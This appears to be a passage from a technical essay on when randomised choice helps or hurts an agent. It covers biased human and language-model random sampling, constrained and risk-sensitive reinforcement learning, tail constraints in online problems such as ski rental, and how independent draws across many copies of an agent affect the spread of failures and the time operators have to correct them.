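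Noise can make a defence look stronger than it is, because many tests use attacks that work poorly when results are noisy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns of this "false sense of robustness" and cites experiments showing that researchers had overestimated the benefits of defences like DiffPure. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that testing a random defence with one run per picture gave unstable results, so it also reports a majority vote over 50 runs.

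A majority vote can also protect against repeated attempts. If a classifier labels an altered picture correctly 90 per cent of the time, it has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten attempts in a row right. If it takes the majority of five runs for each attempt, that chance rises to 92 per cent. But voting lowers accuracy on pictures that the classifier usually gets wrong. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five runs is right only 32 per cent of the time.

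Some researchers have kept the benefits of noise while removing it from the final decision. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws several sets of noise in advance and always takes the majority vote over those same sets. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) lowers the chips' voltage during training, which causes random errors, but runs the finished classifier without those errors.

Repeated sampling also exposes rare bad outputs of language models, because an output that is unlikely in one sample can be likely to appear at least once in thousands.

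### When the draw is biased

These calculations assume that the draw has the intended probabilities. People who try to be random usually fall well short of this. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, analysed sequences from 830 people who each tried to pick 200 random digits from 1 to 9. A simple model predicted the next digit 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for a truly random sequence. The model used how often people repeated a digit, how far they moved across the keypad, and how strongly they favoured digits they hadn't used for a while. An adversary with this model could guess their next digit as often as if they had chosen uniformly among fewer than four digits.

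People keep these habits even when they compete. For *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) had 31 pairs of people play 480 games each. Rock was the favourite move of 52 per cent of players, and scissors of 15 per cent. A program could predict most players' moves better than chance from their earlier ones. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a brain-imaging study, 46 players repeated their previous move 27 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random play.

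Language models can be far more predictable than people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to make each of several random choices 200 times.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
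| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin toss | Heads | 85% | 50% |

When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. Five other families of models also had favourite numbers. If an agent chose among 100 actions this way, an adversary who knew its favourites could catch it 78 per cent of the time, instead of 1 per cent.

The server's random number generator correctly draws each word according to the model's probabilities, but the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Raising the temperature would even out the probabilities, but Jang and colleagues calculate that some of their tasks would need a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2. Asking the model to reason step by step hardly helped either, because it still had to come up with a random number along the way.

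Newer models have similar problems, though not on every task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models' coin tosses were nearly fair when requested in one language and heavily biased in another. Most models favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7 when choosing a whole number from −10 to 10, but most produced nearly uniform four-digit PINs. A model's own description of its choice is not a reliable way to check whether the choice was random. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, two models sometimes described their choices between two options as random, but they had favoured one kind of answer 65 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the test, when random choice would have given about 50 per cent.

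A designer can avoid the problem by letting the model set the probabilities and having an ordinary program make the draw. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution accurately even when it couldn't draw from it. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch, its written probabilities were off by 0.03 on average, while its draws were off by 0.52.

The program's random numbers must be hard to predict as well as evenly spread. A generator seeded with the time of day may pass every statistical test, but an adversary who guesses that time can work out every draw. A generator designed for cryptography, with a secret and unpredictable seed, prevents this. People can use a die, or a computer program as the airport police did with ARMOR, but they have to accept results that don't look random. An officer who redraws whenever the same road comes up two days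 running brings back the pattern in the airport's old hand-made schedules.

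## Average harm or the harm that happens

A random device that works perfectly can still pick the worst action. If an agent plays the trap game with ten actions 1,000 times and draws afresh each time, it hits the trap about 100 times, so its average harm per game is close to the expected value of 0.1. If it plays only once, it either hits the trap or doesn't. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that variable results may not matter to an agent with many similar problems to solve, but they can matter a great deal to one with only a few.

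### Limits on the average

Suppose a factory can run one of two processes each day. The clean process releases no pollutant, while the dirty one makes more goods but releases 10 kilograms. The law sets a limit of 5 kilograms a day. If the limit applies to every day, the factory must always use the clean process. If it applies to the average, the factory can toss a fair coin each morning to choose the process. It then releases 5 kilograms a day on average, but 10 on half of the days. This may be acceptable if the pollutant builds up in a lake and only the total matters, but not if 10 kilograms in one day would kill the fish.

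The standard model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action brings a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to

maximise over *π*: E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_H], subject to E[*c*₁ + … + *c*_H] ≤ *B*.

Here *r*ₕ and *c*ₕ are the reward and cost at step *h*, *H* is the number of steps and *B* is the budget. E is the average over the agent's random choices and chance events in the world. The best policy often has to randomise, because a fixed policy may leave part of the budget unused, as the clean process does.

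Policies of this kind can, for example, make a self-driving car change lanes at random or run out of fuel, as McMahan (2024) notes in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Engineers use them partly because a computer can find the best randomised policy quickly, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. McMahan weakens this argument with a reasonably fast method for finding a deterministic policy as close to the best one as the engineer likes.

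### Limits on every run

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of limit using an agent with two actions. Going left earns 1 unit of reward, causes 1 unit of damage and returns the agent to where it started. Going right ends the run. If average damage per run must not exceed 5, the best policy that ignores the past goes left with probability 5/6 each time.

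| Policy | Average reward | Chance of more than 5 units of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Go left with probability 5/6 | 5 | 33% |
| Go left with probability 0.46 | 0.87 | 1% |
| Go left five times, then right | 5 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0 |

An agent that counts its damage earns as much on average as the first policy and never exceeds the limit. Without a count, the only policy that never exceeds the limit is to go right at once. If the designer keeps the random policy but tightens the average limit until serious damage is rare, most of the reward is lost, as the second row shows. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this loss can be arbitrarily large.

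When a limit must hold on every run, randomising no longer helps the agent meet it. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, consider an agent that must respect such a limit even if an adversary influences how the world responds. Mixing a forbidden action with a safe one to keep the average within the limit only delays the violation, because whenever the agent draws the forbidden action, it reaches a point from which it can no longer be sure of keeping the limit.

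Every action the agent might draw must therefore be safe by itself. In Ganguly and Ghosh's model, the linearity proof applies among the safe actions, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best one. McMahan and Zhu prove a similar result for a world with known probabilities. They start with any randomised policy and, at each step, replace the random draw with whichever of the actions it could produce leads to the highest expected reward. The resulting deterministic policy earns at least as much and stays within any budget the original policy always respected.

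Requiring an agent to keep the limit on every run can reduce its reward. In one of Ganguly and Ghosh's examples, the best policy that does this earns nothing, while a randomised policy that keeps the limit only on average earns 1/2. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under the stricter limit is NP-hard, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. An agent can still find that policy efficiently if it tracks its total cost and that total can take only a modest number of values.

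Sometimes no policy can guarantee that every run stays within a limit on harm. In the trap game, any action might be the trap, so an agent that has to act can't be certain of avoiding harm. It can still limit the probability of harm, and choosing uniformly at random among the *n* actions gives the best guarantee, a probability of 1/*n*. Replacing a limit on average harm with a limit on every run therefore removes the case for randomness only if some action is certain to be safe.

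### The mean of the worst outcomes

A designer can also use a measure that lies between the average and the single worst result. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst fraction *w* of outcomes. For a random cost *X*, it is

CVaR(*X*) = min over *t* of {*t* + E[max(*X* − *t*, 0)]/*w*}.

The best *t* is the cost at which the worst fraction of outcomes begins. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 probability of choosing an action that costs 10 and otherwise chooses one that costs 0. The average cost is 1. The worst fifth of outcomes average 5, because half of them cost 10 and half cost 0, and the worst tenth average 10.

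CVaR reflects chance in the environment as well as in the agent's choice of action. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze with two routes. The short route does less harm on average but has a small chance of doing severe harm, while the long one does a fixed amount of harm that is within the limit. An agent that considers only averages takes the short route without choosing at random, so a deterministic policy can also carry a small risk of severe harm.

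Christianson and colleagues use CVaR to judge randomised rules for problems such as ski rental. They describe CVaR as giving the adversary some control over the agent's draw. The adversary still can't see the result, but it can make any result up to 1/*w* times as likely. It has no control when *w* is 1. As *w* approaches 0, it gains full control and a fixed rule becomes best.

For skis that cost two days' rent, the best fixed rule has a ratio of 1.5, while buying at once with probability 1/3 has an average ratio of 4/3. In a one-day season, buying at once adds 1 to the bill. If the skier looks only at the worst fraction *w* of draws, that extra cost is spread over fewer outcomes, and the ratio becomes

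1 + 1/(3*w*), for *w* of at least 2/3.

The ratio is the same in a longer season. It rises from 1.42 when *w* is 0.8 to 1.5 when *w* is 2/3, so a skier who ignores just the luckiest third of the draws gains nothing from this rule.

No other random rule helps that skier either. To beat 1.5 in a long season, the skier must buy at once with a probability above 1 − *w*, because otherwise the worst fraction consists entirely of draws in which the skier rents first. To beat 1.5 in a one-day season, that probability must be below *w*/2. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is above 2/3.

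The draw helps over a wider range of *w* when skis cost more. If they cost 1,000 days' rent, Christianson and colleagues' results imply that a draw helps when *w* is above 0.18 but not when it is 1/19 or less. If the skier can buy at any moment instead of once a day, some draw always helps, though often very little. When *w* is 0.1, a draw can lower the ratio from 2 by at most 0.002.

Something similar happens to a seller who receives offers between £1 and £100, one at a time, and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The best fixed rule accepts the first offer of at least £10, which guarantees a tenth of the highest offer. A seller who draws the threshold at random can guarantee, on average, more than a quarter of the highest offer. But a seller who judges a rule by the worst half of its outcomes should use the fixed threshold.

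### A cap on every draw

A designer can instead keep the average as the goal and limit how often the result may be bad. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* applies this idea to expensive skis, for which the best fixed rule never has a ratio above 2. The random rule with the best average, 1.58, exceeds 2 with a probability of about 37 per cent if the season ends when rent would have come to half the price of the skis. A programmer who uses random choices to plan a timetable can run the program several times and keep the best plan, but the skier can't try again because the money is already spent.

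Suppose the ratio must never exceed 3, whatever the random draw. The skier must rent until the total rent reaches half the price, because buying earlier could push the ratio above 3 if the season ended immediately afterwards. Under the best rule, the skier buys at that moment with probability 0.34 and otherwise at a random later time, which gives an average ratio of 1.68.

The skier could instead take the original random rule, delete the forbidden buying times and scale up the remaining probabilities. But the average ratio is then 1.77, because the skier buys too late in long seasons. Kraakman, Krekelberg and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Randomized Online Bidding with Tail Constraints*, that deleting the bad draws can upset the balance among the rest and make a different future the worst one.

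If the limit allows occasional exceptions, the best rule can be very irregular. If skis cost 1,000 days' rent and the chance of a ratio above 2 can be at most 18 per cent, the skier might buy during any of six separate periods but never between them. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (Cui and Dinitz, 2025) studies a purchase that lowers the daily cost without eliminating it, such as a more efficient machine. There may then be several best rules, and sometimes all of them must allow buying after the rent has passed the point by which the ordinary skier would always have bought.

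Capping every draw doesn't always mean giving up much. Suppose a company rents computer time in blocks for a job of unknown length, and the job has to start again if it doesn't finish within a block. If the company rents blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, it rents 15 hours in all for a job that needs just over 4. If it keeps doubling, it rents at most 4 times the hours the job needs, and no fixed rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

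The company can pick the length of the first block at random, between 1 and 2 hours, and make each later block twice as long as the one before. Every such sequence still has a ratio of at most 4, but different sequences do badly on different jobs. If the first block lasts 2 to the power *ξ* hours, with *ξ* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average ratio is at most 2/ln 2, or about 2.89, for every job.

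*Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule with a cap of 4 has a better average, a result that Kraakman and colleagues proved independently. The paper also studies a searcher on a long road who doesn't know how far away a target is or in which direction.

| Problem | Best fixed rule | Average of the best draw with the same cap | Average of the best draw without a cap | Worst result without a cap |
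|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski rental, expensive skis | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | No limit |
| Renting blocks of time | 4 | 2.89 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Searching a road | 9 | 5.33 | 4.59 | 10.95 |

In ski rental, only one rule guarantees a ratio of 2, so a skier who insists on that cap has no other rules to randomise among. In the other two problems, many fixed rules have the best possible guarantee, and choosing among them at random lowers the average without making the worst result worse. A designer who cares about individual results can therefore discard every option that would be unacceptable by itself and randomise among the rest. Randomising gives no protection if only one acceptable option is left.

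### A thousand copies of one agent

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the same software, and each copy must take one of the same ten actions. Exactly one action is harmful, each is equally likely to be the harmful one, and nobody knows which. The expected number of failures is 100 however the copies choose, but the spread of possible results depends greatly on how they choose.

| How the copies choose | Chance that none fail | Chance that more than 150 fail | Chance that all fail |
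|---|---|---|---|
| All take the same fixed action | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Each draws an action separately | Almost 0 | Less than 1 in a million | Almost 0 |
| 100 copies take each action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With separate draws, the number of failures is nearly always between 70 and 130. Drawing one action at random and sending it to every copy gives the same results as the first row. That shared draw still protects against an adversary who knows the policy, but it doesn't spread the risk among the copies.

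The method in the last row achieves the smallest possible variation without separate draws, just as a health agency can divide its patients between two treatments. Nekouyan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Selection with Bounded Adaptivity*, use a related idea to sell a limited stock to a series of buyers. A seller who draws one price for the whole stock may set it too high and sell nothing. In their method, the seller uses one random number to set a rising list of prices for successive parts of the stock. Each list covers a range of prices, so the total value of the sales to buyers and seller varies much less between draws.

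Which arrangement is safer depends on how many failures it takes to do lasting damage. Suppose each failure injures one person and the local hospitals can treat 150 people. If all the copies take the same action, there is a 10 per cent chance of overwhelming the hospitals, while separate draws make this extremely unlikely. But suppose instead that each failure leaks the same secret file, so that one failure does as much damage as 1,000. The shared action then has a 10 per cent chance of leaking the file, while separate draws make a leak almost certain. With these numbers, the shared action is less likely to exceed the tolerable number of failures if that number is below about 112, and separate draws are less likely to if it is higher.

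How quickly the operators can notice and correct a failure also matters. Suppose each copy acts once a day, and the operators notice any given failure with probability 1 per cent and stop the harmful action before the next day once they notice one. With separate draws, about 100 copies fail each day, and the expected total number of failures before the operators stop them is 158. With a shared action, the expected total is 100, because nine times out of ten no copy fails, and otherwise the operators are almost certain to notice at least one of the 1,000 failures on the first day.

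But suppose the damage becomes irreversible after 450 failures. The shared action has a 10 per cent chance of passing that level on the first day, before anyone can respond. Separate draws would take about five days to reach it. The operators would have to miss every one of about 400 failures over the first four days, and the chance of that is 1.8 per cent. In this case, separate draws cause more harm on average but make disaster less likely, because they give the operators time to act.

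If failures are obvious and most of the copies can wait, a trial is better than either arrangement. The operators can have ten copies take one action while the other 990 wait. If the ten succeed, the rest can take the same action. If they fail, the rest can take any other action, since only one is harmful. The expected number of failures is 1, and the maximum is 10. A trial is much less useful if the harm takes months to appear.

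Random draws spread the risk only if they are independent. Copies that start from the same random seed will all draw the same action. Copies of a language model that make the random choice themselves may also mostly pick the same action, because models such as GPT-4o strongly favour certain numbers when asked for a random one. Operators can avoid this by giving each copy its own unpredictable seed or by assigning the actions from a list. Neither method helps if all ten actions rely on the same faulty database, because every copy can then fail whichever action it takes.
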